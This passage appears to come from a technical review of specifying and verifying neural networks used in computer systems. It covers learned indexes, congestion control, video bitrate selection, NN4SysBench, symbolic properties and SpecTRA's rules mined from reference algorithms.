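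The index has two further advantages. The database can look up the correct position of every key it contains, and positions increase with the keys. Any missing key must therefore belong between its two neighbours, so two known positions are enough to bound the answer for infinitely many possible keys. Pensieve has no known answers to start from in ordinary situations.

Revising the specifications also takes little effort. An inserted record moves all later records up by one position, and a program can regenerate the boxes from the new list. Until then, the old proof still bounds the error. After m insertions, an existing key has moved by at most m positions, so the prediction for it is within ε + m of its new position.

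If a program can look up the correct answer, a conventional algorithm already does the job, and a neural network can only do it faster or with less memory. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the verified index handled 9.8 million lookups per second in batches on a graphics processor, against 5.1 million for a B-tree on an ordinary processor. A single lookup took 351 microseconds, against about 0.2 for the B-tree. An existing learned index made of small, simple models handled 24.5 million lookups per second, and its predictions were never more than eight positions off. Wei and colleagues blame the slow single lookups on unoptimised code and data transfer to the graphics processor, and they expect neural networks to do better with keys that have many dimensions. The formula does not directly apply to such keys, because they have no single sorted order.

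The choice of ε also determines how useful the guarantee is. With ε = 1,000, the database may have to search 2,001 positions, which takes up to 11 comparisons. Searching all 120,000 keys in the training data without an index would take up to 17. The specification is correct and covers the whole key range, but on its own it guarantees only six fewer comparisons.

### Specifications for the other four components

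The memory manager has no list in which to look up the right answer. Its network receives the chain of function calls that led to a request for memory and predicts how long the program will keep the block. The specification relies on programmers, who know what their objects are for and can assign them to expected classes, from shortest-lived to longest-lived. Recording how long objects last takes less effort than making these assignments and reconsidering them when the program changes. Wei and colleagues built their training data by logging 60,000 memory allocations in Redis, a program that stores data in memory. But a log shows only how long objects lasted in that run, and a different workload might keep them for longer.

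The rule is also lenient. Wei and colleagues describe five lifetime classes, although their network has four outputs. If the expected class is the middle one, three of the five possible predictions are acceptable. A network that always predicted the middle class would break the rule only for the shortest-lived and longest-lived objects.

Cardinality estimation predicts how many rows a query will return, which the database uses to decide how to carry out the query. Wei and colleagues wrote a rule for these estimates that covers two columns of Wikipedia's table of pages. Under the rule, a query for pages between 1,000 and 2,000 bytes long cannot return more rows than a query for pages between 1,000 and 3,000 bytes. This is true whatever the database contains, so nobody has to run either query or update the rule when the data change. The expert does have to get the direction right for each limit,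 because raising the upper limit of a range widens the query while raising the lower limit narrows it.

The rule for storage has the same form but weaker support. It compares two requests that differ only in the length of the queue ahead of them. A longer queue normally means a longer wait, but this is a common-sense assumption about the device, not a logical truth, and flash drives have complicated internals.

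The requirements for Aurora and Pensieve constrained only extreme situations, whereas monotonicity lets an expert constrain ordinary ones too. But monotonicity restricts how the estimates for a pair of queries compare, and alone it does not exclude any particular estimate for a single query. An estimator that answered "1,000 rows" to every query would be monotonic and useless. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to how much the rule restricts the estimates, even though every query belongs to some pair that it constrains.

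A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, used to check whether an item may be in it. It sometimes gives a false positive, which means it reports a possible match for an item that is not in the set. The designer knows the set in advance, so the correct answer is available for every item, as it is for the index. Wei and colleagues used 300,000 crime locations in Boston, and the network had to determine from latitude and longitude whether a crime had occurred there. The general specification limits both false positives and missed members. The experiment's limit of 2.5 per cent covers only false positives, so a network that answered "no" everywhere would meet it. By default, this limit is on the share of the map's area that gets a false positive. If real queries concentrate on a few streets, the share of wrong answers could be quite different, and an expert would have to supply a more realistic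 distribution.

### Training until the verifier finds no violation

Ouroboros combines training and verification in a loop:

1. Train the network on the ordinary data.
2. Run the verifier, and stop if the network meets every specification.
3. Otherwise collect counterexamples, add them to the training data with suitable outputs, and train again.

For the index, the program can find a suitable output by working out where the missing key would be inserted. For other components, the specification may rule out an output without determining the correct one. Suppose the output must stay below 10 whenever the input is below 10, and the network returns 20 for an input of 5. Ouroboros then adds a penalty of max(f(x) − 10, 0), here 10, to the training loss. The penalty pushes the output down to the limit, and the ordinary training data determine its exact value.

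Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, but a network can break a rule in many places. Wei and colleagues modified their verifier to return several counterexamples from different parts of the input space, and they sample more points around each one. Before they verify the network again, they test it on old counterexamples and send it straight back to training if it fails.

They compared adding counterexamples to the training data with leaving the data unchanged and penalising the network according to the verifier's limits on its output. On an index with 145,000 keys, adding counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while the penalty method had not finished after 24 hours. They also considered override rules, which correct a bad output after the network produces it, but the extra check would slow down the index, which is meant to be fast.

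The loop may never succeed. In the 2021 experiment, six of the ten linear models met a bound of ε = 100 immediately. When a model still failed after five rounds of retraining, Tan and colleagues raised its bound by 50. Three models passed at 150 after six rounds, and one passed at 200 after 13. This compromise is reasonable for an index, because a looser bound only makes the final search longer, but relaxing a rule against frozen pictures would do more harm.

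In the 2023 version, where ε was 1,000, the largest network in the index passed after its first round of training. That version also replaced the linear models with small neural networks, so the looser bound may not be the only reason.

### What verification cost and what it achieved

Wei and colleagues trained each component in three ways: normally, with a simple version of the loop, and with Ouroboros. They compared the normal and verified networks on two sets of test data. Each cell in the last two columns gives the normal network's figure first.

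| Component | Training time in seconds: normal / simple loop / Ouroboros | Accuracy on ordinary test data (%) | Accuracy on specification tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 34 / 47 / 47 | not compared | not compared |
| Memory manager | 5 / 175 / 25 | 86.0 / 87.6 | 23.2 / 100 |
| Cardinality estimator | 19 / 114 / 43 | 88.9 / 88.0 | 1.6 / 100 |
| Storage latency predictor | 3 / 90 / 47 | 96.1 / 97.7 | 1.9 / 100 |
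| Bloom filter | 1 / over 600 / 474 | 99.9 / 99.5 | 4.7 / 78.6 |

The computing time is short in absolute terms. Even the Bloom filter took less than eight minutes, compared with one second for normal training. None of these times includes the work of choosing and writing the specifications, which Wei and colleagues did not measure.

The specification tests make normal networks look worse than they are, because the tests contain only counterexamples that the verifier found during training. Some version of the network had already failed on each of these inputs, and a normal network is likely to fail on many of them too. The normal estimator's score of 1.6 per cent therefore does not mean that it violates monotonicity on 98.4 per cent of all queries. The perfect scores are also expected, because training stops only when the verifier has proved that no violations remain. The Bloom filter scores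 lower because its specification allows some errors and because many counterexamples lie close to the boundary between "yes" and "no".

The results on ordinary data are more informative. Verified networks lost at most 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and two gained. Wei and colleagues credit the gain in latency prediction to the monotonicity rule, which they regard as common sense about storage. They report one figure per network, so a gain of 1.6 points could also be due to chance.

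The Bloom filter is the best evidence that a specification can reveal a fault that ordinary tests miss. The normal network was 99.9 per cent accurate on test data but had a false-positive rate of 56.2 per cent, probably because the data list places where crimes occurred, so a test drawn from them rarely includes other places. The verified network reduced the rate to 2.2 per cent. A conventional Bloom filter achieved 2.0 per cent with a sixth of the memory, and answered a single query in 3 microseconds instead of 85.

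### How far the templates reach

Ouroboros supports only plain feed-forward networks, so Wei and colleagues simplified some of the original designs. For example, they cut the latency predictor's inputs from 31 to nine. The largest of their five components has 13 inputs and the Bloom filter has two, compared with 30 for Aurora. Having few inputs matters because the method for probabilistic specifications divides the input space into boxes, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

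Wei and colleagues concede that their three templates are not comprehensive. They chose the five components partly so that every template would have an example, and left out others whose specifications would have been similar. Their success with these five therefore doesn't show how often the templates would fit a system picked at random. None of the templates can directly express a requirement that something eventually happens, such as that Aurora eventually speeds up on a clear link.

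Templates reduce the work of formalising a rule more than the work of choosing it. Tan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that specifications still required "significant manual efforts", and described their own as ad hoc. They called the rule for the index straightforward but doubted that the same would be true for more complicated components such as concurrency control, which keeps a database consistent when many users change it at once.

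### NN4SysBench and the verification competition

Several of the same researchers turned specifications of this kind into NN4SysBench, a suite of test problems for verifiers. He, Wei and colleagues introduced it in a workshop paper, *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*. In 2024, Lin, He and colleagues published a fuller version, *NN4SysBench*, which covers six applications: learned indexes, cardinality estimation, Bloom filters, congestion control, video streaming and cluster scheduling. They added a temporal template for requirements that must hold eventually, and they check these requirements by joining several copies of the network, as Eliyahu and colleagues had done for Aurora.

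Lin and colleagues chose well-known applications, preferably with public code and earlier attempts at verification. They based the rules on their own understanding of each system and borrowed some from earlier work. Three of them show the range:

- When download conditions are good, a video player should not choose the worst picture quality.
- When network conditions are better, a sender should increase its rate by at least as much.
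- A user should not get a job scheduled earlier by asking for more resources.

The requirement about resources protects the system from users who exaggerate their needs. It is a different type of requirement from the DeepRM ones, which described a few fixed queues.

A program generates the test cases from rule templates. Its user chooses how many to make and sets a random seed. Lin and colleagues varied the size of the networks, the number of inputs that can change and the width of the boxes to produce both easy and hard problems. This is sensible for comparing verifiers, but they may have chosen a box's width because it makes a useful test, not because an expert believes the rule holds throughout the box.

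They call the specifications "subjective" and describe many of them as "better-to-obey" rather than compulsory. They also retrained all the networks themselves, so a violation does not show that the original system is unsafe. They consider how to design high-quality specifications for such systems an open question.

Most verifiers can check only rules about a single run of a network. Monotonicity compares two runs, so Lin and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and add a final step that subtracts the second output from the first. For cardinality, this difference must not be positive when the first query selects fewer rows. On their test machine, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, took 2 to 9 seconds on average for the congestion-control and video-streaming problems, and 150 seconds for the largest cardinality estimator.

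Lin and colleagues also suggest a way to shorten the specification of the index, which in their version has 150,000 entries. If a verifier proves that the network is monotonic, and a developer checks that its prediction for every existing key is within ε of the correct value, then the prediction for a missing key between Kᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁ must be at least f(Kᵢ), which is at least DB(Kᵢ) − ε, and at most f(Kᵢ₊₁), which is at most DB(Kᵢ₊₁) + ε. These are the limits in the formula for the gap. One monotonicity rule and an ordinary run of the network for each of the 150,000 keys would therefore replace the 150,000 verified boxes.

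Part of NN4SysBench is used in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 systems networks and 182 specifications for the latest edition. Two of the networks are indexes, four estimate cardinality and five choose video bitrates. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists six video networks for the previous edition. Neither edition includes congestion control, scheduling or Bloom filters. The rules for all three tasks limit error, and those for cardinality and video also require monotonicity. A new version of the competition's specification language can refer to several runs of a network in one rule, which should make the doubled networks unnecessary.

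Verifiers have become very capable. Across all subjects in the contest's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the contest awards the same points for proving a rule whether the rule is good or poor.

Three of NN4SysBench's creators also worked with Chaudhary on deriving specifications automatically. Chaudhary and colleagues call expert-written specifications labour-intensive and hard to scale, and then tested the competition's specifications against observed behaviour.

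## One property for a whole operating region: symbolic properties of learned network controllers

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) applies rules including monotonicity to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The expert states how two related decisions should compare, and a verifier checks the comparison across the whole range of inputs the controller may receive.

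### Point properties and symbolic properties

Let π(x) be the action that a controller takes on input x. A point property fixes one input p and one reference action a, and constrains what happens nearby:

for all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(a, π(p + s)) ≤ d

Here s is a small shift of the inputs, f measures how far the action moves, and d is the tolerated change. A symbolic property leaves the starting point open:

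for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

X is the operating region, a box that gives every input its full range or most of it.

For example, Pensieve might choose 300 kilobits per second in a state with four seconds of buffer and a slow connection. A point property would require it to stay near that choice when the readings shift by up to 0.01. The symbolic version requires the same stability around every state in the region, whatever bitrate Pensieve chooses there.

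A property that covers a whole region must tolerate some change in the chosen bitrate. Dethise and colleagues could require no change at all around their two inputs, but a controller that uses more than one bitrate across a region cannot meet that requirement everywhere. Somewhere in the region its choice switches, and two nearly identical inputs get different bitrates.

Zangooei and colleagues use two kinds of property. For robustness, every input may shift by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the change in the action. For monotonicity, only chosen inputs shift, and only one way, and f measures only change in the wrong direction.

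They describe earlier verification work on such controllers as limited to point properties. This is a little harsh, because the rule for poor conditions that Amir and colleagues checked on Aurora allows any sending ratio from 2 upwards, and Lin and colleagues had already compared two copies of a network in NN4SysBench.

### From one property to a list of queries

The program that Zangooei and colleagues wrote, diffRL, turns a symbolic property into questions that existing verifiers accept:

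1. It makes two copies of the network. The first receives x and the second x + s, and the verifier may choose any x in X and any permitted s.
2. It lists the pairs of actions that would break the property.
3. For each pair (i, j), it asks whether some x and s make output i the largest in the first copy and output j the largest in the second.
4. If any such query has a solution, the solution is a counterexample. If none has, the property holds throughout X.

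With L¹ and L² for the outputs of the two copies and S for the permitted shifts, each query reads

∃ x ∈ X, s ∈ S: L¹ₜ ≤ L¹ᵢ for every t, and L²ₜ ≤ L²ⱼ for every t

The property is split into a list of pairs because verifiers work well with inequalities between known outputs, but not with "whichever output is largest". The split loses no precision.

Suppose monotonicity means that higher throughput should never make Pensieve move down three or more levels among its six bitrates. Six changes would break this rule: from 1850 to 300, from 2850 to 300 or 750, and from 4300 to 300, 750 or 1200. Each change needs its own query. Robustness also forbids the reverse changes, so it needs 12 queries. At the tolerance that Zangooei and colleagues chose, a controller with 30 actions needs 105 queries for monotonicity and 210 for robustness.

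Aurora outputs a single number, so it needs no pairs. Here that number is the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, from which the sender draws its rate change. The property is violated when the mean is at least 0.25 in one copy and at most −0.25 in the other. At exactly those values, the sender would speed up in the first copy and slow down in the second about 48 per cent of the time (Φ(0.5)²; the paper gives about 40 per cent). If the mean were zero in both copies, this would still happen a quarter of the time. With Aurora's original step size, the smallest violation changes a 0.6 per cent speed-up into a 0.6 per cent slowdown, which few users would notice.

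### Nine properties for three controllers

The third controller, CMARS, comes from Zangooei's own earlier work. It divides a mobile base station's radio capacity among slices, which are groups of users with similar service needs. Each controller got one robustness property and two monotonicity properties, all with ε = 0.01.

| Controller | Monotonicity properties | Change that counts as a violation |
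|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Higher throughput should not lower the bitrate; nor should a fuller buffer | 3 or more of 6 bitrates |
| CMARS | More demand from other slices should not raise a slice's share; a worse radio channel should not lower it | 8 or more of 15 levels, or 16 or more of 30 |
| Aurora | If more packets get through, speeding up should not become slowing down; nor if delay falls | Mean output crosses from 0.25 to −0.25 |

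Marabou, α,β-CROWN and the general-purpose optimiser Gurobi each had 600 seconds per query on the networks they could handle. The results are counts of queries, not shares of the region, because every query covers the whole box. If any query is violated, the property fails.

For CMARS, the table gives the numbers of queries proved safe, violated and undecided, in that order, from the verifier that settled the most.

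| CMARS network | Demand from other slices | Radio channel | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 levels | 21 / 7 / 0 | 21 / 7 / 0 | 42 / 14 / 0 |
| 2 layers, 30 levels | 104 / 1 / 0 | 104 / 1 / 0 | 208 / 2 / 0 |
| 3 layers, 15 levels | 0 / 20 / 8 | 0 / 19 / 9 | 0 / 41 / 15 |
| 3 layers, 30 levels | 94 / 1 / 10 | 94 / 1 / 10 | 189 / 4 / 17 |

All four networks break all three properties, though the second breaks them for only a few pairs of actions. In one of its counterexamples, the base station is almost idle, and a shift of 0.001 in the inputs moves the allocation from 3 units to 29. In the smaller two-layer network, a small shift cuts an allocation from 9 units to 1 while many devices are active.

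Zangooei and colleagues argue that point properties would probably miss such cases. That is plausible for a jump that depends on a thousandth of an input's range, but they did not run point checks on the same networks to compare. They also don't show how often a real base station would reach these inputs.

The evaluation used two sizes of Pensieve network and regions covering between 60 and 100 per cent of each input's range. For the larger network at the end of training, three buffer-property queries were proved safe, one was violated and two were undecided at 80 per cent. At 100 per cent, two were proved safe, one was violated and three were undecided. The robustness property had exactly twice as many queries in each category. For the throughput property, a few violations remained at the end of training, and some queries that a verifier had proved safe at an earlier stage later failed.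 A proof therefore has to be repeated after every retraining. The smaller network, with about a quarter of the weights, achieved almost the same reward and had about 45 per cent fewer undecided throughput queries.

For Aurora at 70 per cent, all three verifiers proved all three properties. At 100 per cent, Gurobi found a violation of each property, and the other two verifiers ran out of time.

The regions are smaller than these percentages suggest, because the percentages apply to each input separately. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so keeping 70 per cent of each range leaves about 4 per cent of the full box (0.7⁹). For Pensieve at 80 per cent, even if only 19 of the 25 inputs vary, the figure is 1.4 per cent. The reduced box also leaves out both ends of every range. At 60 per cent it omits the lowest fifth of buffer readings, although the buffer property exists because a nearly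 empty buffer is dangerous. If Zangooei and colleagues trimmed Aurora's ranges in the same way, the 70 per cent proof also does not cover the clear link in the 2021 requirements, where delay is at its minimum and every packet arrives. The older rules for extreme conditions are still needed there.

Wide regions also take a long time to check. Zangooei and colleagues plot their running times without listing them, but their time limit implies that the 210 robustness queries for one CMARS network could take one verifier up to 35 hours. Most of the 2021 checks on Aurora took seconds. Wide regions also often required more than one verifier. For about 60 per cent of the throughput queries settled on the larger Pensieve network, one of the two usable verifiers failed to settle the query.

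### What the expert still writes

All the properties share one general formula. For each one, a person chooses the kind of property, the limits of the region, which inputs shift, the direction and size of the shift, and how much change is tolerated.

The robustness property needed little more than a new region and a new tolerance to carry over from Pensieve to CMARS. Monotonicity took more thought because someone had to decide, for each controller, which input should affect the decision and in which direction. Aurora also needed a different way to compare outputs. Zangooei and colleagues sketch similar properties for QueuePilot, which manages queues in routers, and FIRM, which allocates resources to cloud services, but did not test them. The method doesn't yet suit controllers whose actions have no natural order, such as DeepRM, where job numbers are only labels.

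The expert also has to foresee exceptions. Zangooei and colleagues describe a sender that reads its last few bandwidth measurements and should normally slow down when bandwidth falls. If the earlier measurements show a rising trend, one lower reading at the end may not justify slowing down, so the researchers would add a constraint to exclude such histories from X.

Aurora's packet property may also need this kind of exception. It lets each of the three recent acknowledgement ratios rise separately. If only the oldest one rises, delivery appears to be getting worse, and slowing down may well be the right response.

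The throughput property for Pensieve raises the measured throughput but keeps every recorded download time fixed, so a counterexample may describe a history that could not occur, as with whiRL. Zangooei and colleagues recommend narrowing the input limits when this happens, so a person still has to examine the counterexamples.

### Expert properties as a training signal

An expert's property can also shape the controller during training. Reintrainer does this by adjusting rewards according to how far the network is from satisfying the property. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) tested it on six standard control tasks, none of them a computer system, and wrote only one property for each. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, the property is that it should not accelerate left when it is moving right at high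 speed at the bottom. The penalty for a violation grows with the state's distance from the edge of the region where the property applies, with more weight given to inputs that have more influence on the output.

A verifier proved the property for every final Reintrainer network. Networks from ordinary training already satisfied it in three of the six tasks. Reintrainer's average rewards were equal to or slightly better than those of ordinary training, though for several tasks the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. However, the properties were narrow and the tasks were simple.

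Canopy applies a similar idea to congestion control. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, the first version of the work, started from Orca, whose network multiplies the congestion window set by CUBIC (the amount of data a sender may have in transit) by anything from a quarter to four. They wrote two properties and trained a separate controller for each:

- If recent queuing delays are all in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow. If they are all in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
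- An error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 per cent.

At each training step, the verifier takes the current network readings, replaces the delay with the whole range given in the property, and computes limits on the resulting window. The share of the range between those limits that obeys the property becomes part of the reward. A yes-or-no verdict would give the controller little to learn from, because early in training the answer is nearly always no. The project is now called *Canopy*, and its page describes this graded feedback as the main advance over earlier verification. The check lies between a point property and a symbolic one, because the delay varies widely while the other readings stay at their current values.

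The controller trained on the delay property provably obeyed it at 50 to 71 per cent of time steps, depending on the type of link and the part of the property. This was 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's rate. On links with large buffers, its 95th-percentile delays were 29 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's, but it used 7.5 per cent less of the available bandwidth on the most variable of those links. Training ran at about a fifth of its normal speed. Noisy readings reduced the utilisation of the controller trained for robustness by at most 2 per cent, and Orca's by up to 18 per cent.

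Yang, Saxena and colleagues gave the property a quarter of the weight in the reward. When they raised this to three quarters, delays fell by another 42 per cent, but utilisation fell by 10.1 per cent. The property describes only part of what a good controller should do, and a network that follows it more closely does worse on some of the other parts.

### Does a broader property save effort?

A symbolic property clearly takes less expert effort than point properties written one at a time. If each of Aurora's nine inputs had a range of 1, covering the region with boxes 0.02 wide would take 50⁹ boxes, or about two quadrillion. For robustness, though, an expert could write one template and have a program apply it to thousands of recorded states, because the reference action is whatever the network chose. The expert would write about as much as for the symbolic property, but only the symbolic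 property gives a guarantee for the inputs between the recorded ones.

That guarantee is weak for any single input, because a rule that has to be acceptable everywhere needs a generous tolerance. Pensieve can cut the bitrate from 4300 to 1850 kilobits per second when throughput rises and still satisfy its property. These drops can add up, because the property only compares inputs up to 0.01 apart. The bitrate could fall from 4300 to 1850, then to 750, then to 300, while the throughput reading rises by little more than 0.02. Without the tolerance, the property would amount to full monotonicity, and the bitrate could never fall as throughput rose. A network that always chose the same action would also pass, as with the cardinality estimator, so Zangooei and colleagues regard the properties as safety checks for controllers that already perform well.

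A mistake in a broad property also affects more states. The paper's general formula for an action that should rise with an input subtracts in the wrong order, so it limits increases in the action instead of decreases. The list of forbidden pairs for Pensieve shows that the experiments did not repeat this mistake. If they had, the verifier would have checked the wrong property across the whole region, whereas a mistake in one point property affects only a small neighbourhood. However, nine short properties are much easier to proofread than several hundred.

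No one has measured how many hours either approach takes. Symbolic properties probably save writing time, but experts spend some of that time setting the region and the tolerance and deciding which counterexamples matter. Zangooei and colleagues also mention, but did not try, putting a different policy in the second copy, such as a trusted hand-designed algorithm, and searching for inputs on which the two policies disagree by more than d. The expert would then not have to say which way each input should push the decision.

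## Specifications derived from the algorithms that the networks replace

A trusted hand-designed algorithm can also supply the specifications. Chaudhary and colleagues call such algorithms references, and their program SpecTRA (Specifications from Trustworthy Reference Algorithms) turns recordings of the references' behaviour into rules for the networks that compete with these algorithms. Experts built the references according to their understanding of correct behaviour, and operators have tested them in production for years. Chaudhary and colleagues use the references as image classification uses human labels. They hypothesize that a network is more trustworthy if it does what at least one reference would have done, but they don't claim that the references perform best.

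### Four references and their recordings

SpecTRA uses two references for each task:

- For video streaming, the buffer-based algorithm chooses a bitrate from the amount of video in the buffer. Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts the throughput and picks the bitrate that promises the best score over the next few chunks.
- For congestion control, CUBIC speeds up until packets go missing and then backs off. Google's BBR estimates the capacity and minimum delay of the link and sets its rate from those.

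SpecTRA allows any output that at least one reference algorithm produced, so rules derived from a single reference would copy its quirks, while rules derived from many would forbid very little.

The program works from recordings of a reference algorithm's inputs and outputs. It doesn't need the source code or the ability to run the algorithm, which matters for congestion controllers in operating system kernels. Chaudhary and colleagues ran the two video algorithms in Pensieve's training simulator on its 128 public network traces and kept another 143 traces for testing. For BBR and CUBIC, they took logs from Pantheon, a public test platform for congestion control, and retrained two Aurora networks under similar conditions.

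### From recordings to boxes

In principle, one could ask both references about every possible input and list the outputs they chose. Such a list would be exact but infinitely long, and recordings rarely show both references at the same input. SpecTRA therefore works with small regions:

1. Divide the range of each input feature into equal parts, 100 for video and 50 for congestion control. This cuts the input space into cells.
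2. Keep the cells that contain at least a set share of every reference's recordings.
3. Pool the outputs that the references chose in each cell.
4. Drop any cell where the pool contains every possible output, since it gives no guidance.
5. Go through the possible sets of allowed outputs, starting with the smallest. For each set, collect the cells whose pooled outputs all belong to it, and group neighbouring cells with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that leaves out isolated points.
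6. Draw the smallest box around each cluster. The box becomes the precondition, and the pooled outputs of the cluster become the postcondition.

Suppose that in one cell the buffer holds just over four seconds, the last two downloads took about four seconds each and the one before took about six. The buffer-based algorithm always chose 300 kilobits per second there, while MPC sometimes chose 300 and sometimes 750. The pool is then

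{300} ∪ {300, 750} = {300, 750}

Four of the six bitrates are missing from it, so SpecTRA keeps the cell. Nearby cells with the same pool, or with 300 alone, join the cluster. One of the published rules has this form, with b for the buffer and d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the last three download times, most recent first, all in seconds:

4.0 ≤ b ≤ 5.0 ∧ 2.8 ≤ d₁ ≤ 6.6 ∧ 2.8 ≤ d₂ ≤ 6.6 ∧ 5.4 ≤ d₃ ≤ 9.2 ⇒ R ∈ {300, 750}

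The rule is sensible because the player has about one chunk buffered and chunks are arriving no faster than it plays them. It also covers a case that the 2021 experts left open, in which either of the two lowest bitrates is acceptable.

The limits in the published rules lie on a grid with steps of about 0.35 seconds for the buffer and 1.3 seconds for download times, so this box spans 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cells. The rule applies in all of them, including any that had no recordings and any where a reference chose something else.

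### The optimisation problem

Chaudhary and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. Let Γ be the set of cells that survive step 4 and Ψ a set of specifications. The representation Rep(S) of one specification is the share of Γ inside its box, and the coverage Cov(Ψ) is the share of Γ inside at least one box. With lᵢ and uᵢ for the limits on feature i, the task is to

minimise, over Ψ: Σ (u₁ − l₁)(u₂ − l₂)…(uₙ − lₙ), summed over every S in Ψ

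subject to: Cov(Ψ) ≥ c; Rep(S) ≥ r for every S; every S allows at most m outputs

The sum is the total volume of the boxes, and keeping it small limits how far the rules extend beyond the recordings. The threshold r prevents a long list of tiny boxes, and m prevents postconditions that allow everything.

The six steps approximate the solution because there are far too many ways to group the cells to find it exactly. Chaudhary and colleagues set c to 1, which makes full coverage of Γ the target, and r to 0.01. For video, they set m to 5 of the 6 bitrates. Aurora outputs a continuous number, so they reduced it to its sign ("faster", "slower" or "no change") and set m to 2 of these 3. SpecTRA took less than 30 seconds per application and produced 30 rules for video and one for congestion control.

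### What the rules require

Of the 30 video rules, one allows two bitrates, ten allow three, ten allow four and nine allow five. All the rules apply at once, so where boxes overlap, a player may choose only a bitrate that every applicable rule allows.

Every rule allows 750 kilobits per second, so a player that always chose that bitrate would satisfy the whole set. One that always chose 300 would break only one rule. The rules guard against bitrates that are too high and do almost nothing to prevent ones that are too low. Yet the fault that the 2021 experts found in Pensieve was that it streamed a whole video at the lowest quality on a good connection.

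The broadest rule covers buffers from 4 to 14.8 seconds and download times from 0.2 to 11.8 seconds, and forbids only the top bitrate, 4300. The other 29 boxes all lie inside this one. No rule applies when the buffer holds more than 14.8 seconds, although it can hold up to 60. The box is probably this wide because the search must achieve full coverage, so it continues to sets of five allowed bitrates after the tighter rules leave cells uncovered.

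The congestion rule is weaker still, because it only requires the sender to change its rate, in either direction. It applies when the last four intervals have latency gradients between about −1 and 0.29, latency ratios from 1.0 to 1.88 and sending ratios up to 17.18. A sender could satisfy the rule by speeding up while 16 of every 17 packets were lost, or by slowing down forever on a perfect link.

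### Support and confidence

Chaudhary and colleagues judge a set of rules by two numbers, which they adapted from research on mining specifications from ordinary programs. Let D be the recorded decisions of one algorithm, and D′ those whose input satisfies the precondition of at least one rule. Then

support = |D′| / |D|

confidence = the share of D′ in which the output satisfies every rule that applies

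If the rules apply to 950 of 1,000 decisions and the algorithm's choices satisfy them in 760 of those, support is 0.95 and confidence is 0.80. Support measures coverage over one algorithm's recordings. Unlike Cov(Ψ), it also counts inputs for which the reference algorithms together chose every possible output.

They scored the experts' rules for Aurora and Pensieve in the same way. Each table cell gives the figure for training recordings first, then the figure for test recordings.

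| Algorithm | Support, SpecTRA | Confidence, SpecTRA | Support, 2021 rules | Confidence, 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based | 0.95 / 0.96 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 0.99 |
| MPC | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| Pensieve, small | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Pensieve, medium | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.91 |
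| Pensieve, big | 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| BBR | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.38 |
| CUBIC | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.001 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.42 |
| Aurora, small | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Aurora, medium | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Aurora, original | 1.0 / 0.99 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 1.0 / 0.05 |

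The comparison is unfair to the experts in one respect, because most of their rules forbid a bad decision only if it continues for several steps or forever. To score single decisions, Chaudhary and colleagues forbade each bad state outright, so a sender on a clear link must speed up at every step instead of eventually. BBR and CUBIC often hold or reduce their rate for good reasons, so their low confidence under the experts' rules is weak evidence about the quality of those rules. Support depends only on the preconditions, so this change should affect it less.

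By that measure, the experts' rules do cover very few situations. They applied to at most 9 per cent of any reference's decisions, and to one in a thousand of the decisions in CUBIC's training recordings.

SpecTRA's high support figures need careful reading because one box contains all the others. The support of the whole set is therefore the support of the rule that forbids 4300 when the buffer is below 14.8 seconds. The buffer-based algorithm spent 95 per cent of its time in that box. The rule that allows only 300 and 750 must apply to a smaller share, which Chaudhary and colleagues don't report. For congestion control, they also discarded recordings outside Aurora's normal training range before computing the support.

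SpecTRA's rules cover between 13 and 31 per cent of Pensieve's decisions, a far smaller share than for the references. Pensieve probably keeps more than 14.8 seconds of video in its buffer most of the time, and SpecTRA's set has no rules for that range. For the small Pensieve network, the experts' rules had higher support than SpecTRA's, at 0.27 against 0.17 in training and 0.25 against 0.13 in testing. The experts' rule for fast downloads has no upper limit on the buffer, so it still applies when the buffer is comfortably full.

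A rule with high support can still pass a bad controller, as happened with the medium Aurora network. After retraining, the network earned a reward of 1,380 in the test conditions, compared with 3,274 for the same design with its original training and 631 for an untrained network. SpecTRA's generated rule applied to 96 per cent of the retrained network's test decisions, and the network never broke it. The experts' hand-written rules applied to only 34 per cent, but the network broke them in 99 per cent of those cases. Chaudhary and colleagues do not say which rule it broke, but a sender that keeps slowing down on a clear link would produce this pattern, since its low rate keeps the link clear.

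### The competition's rules

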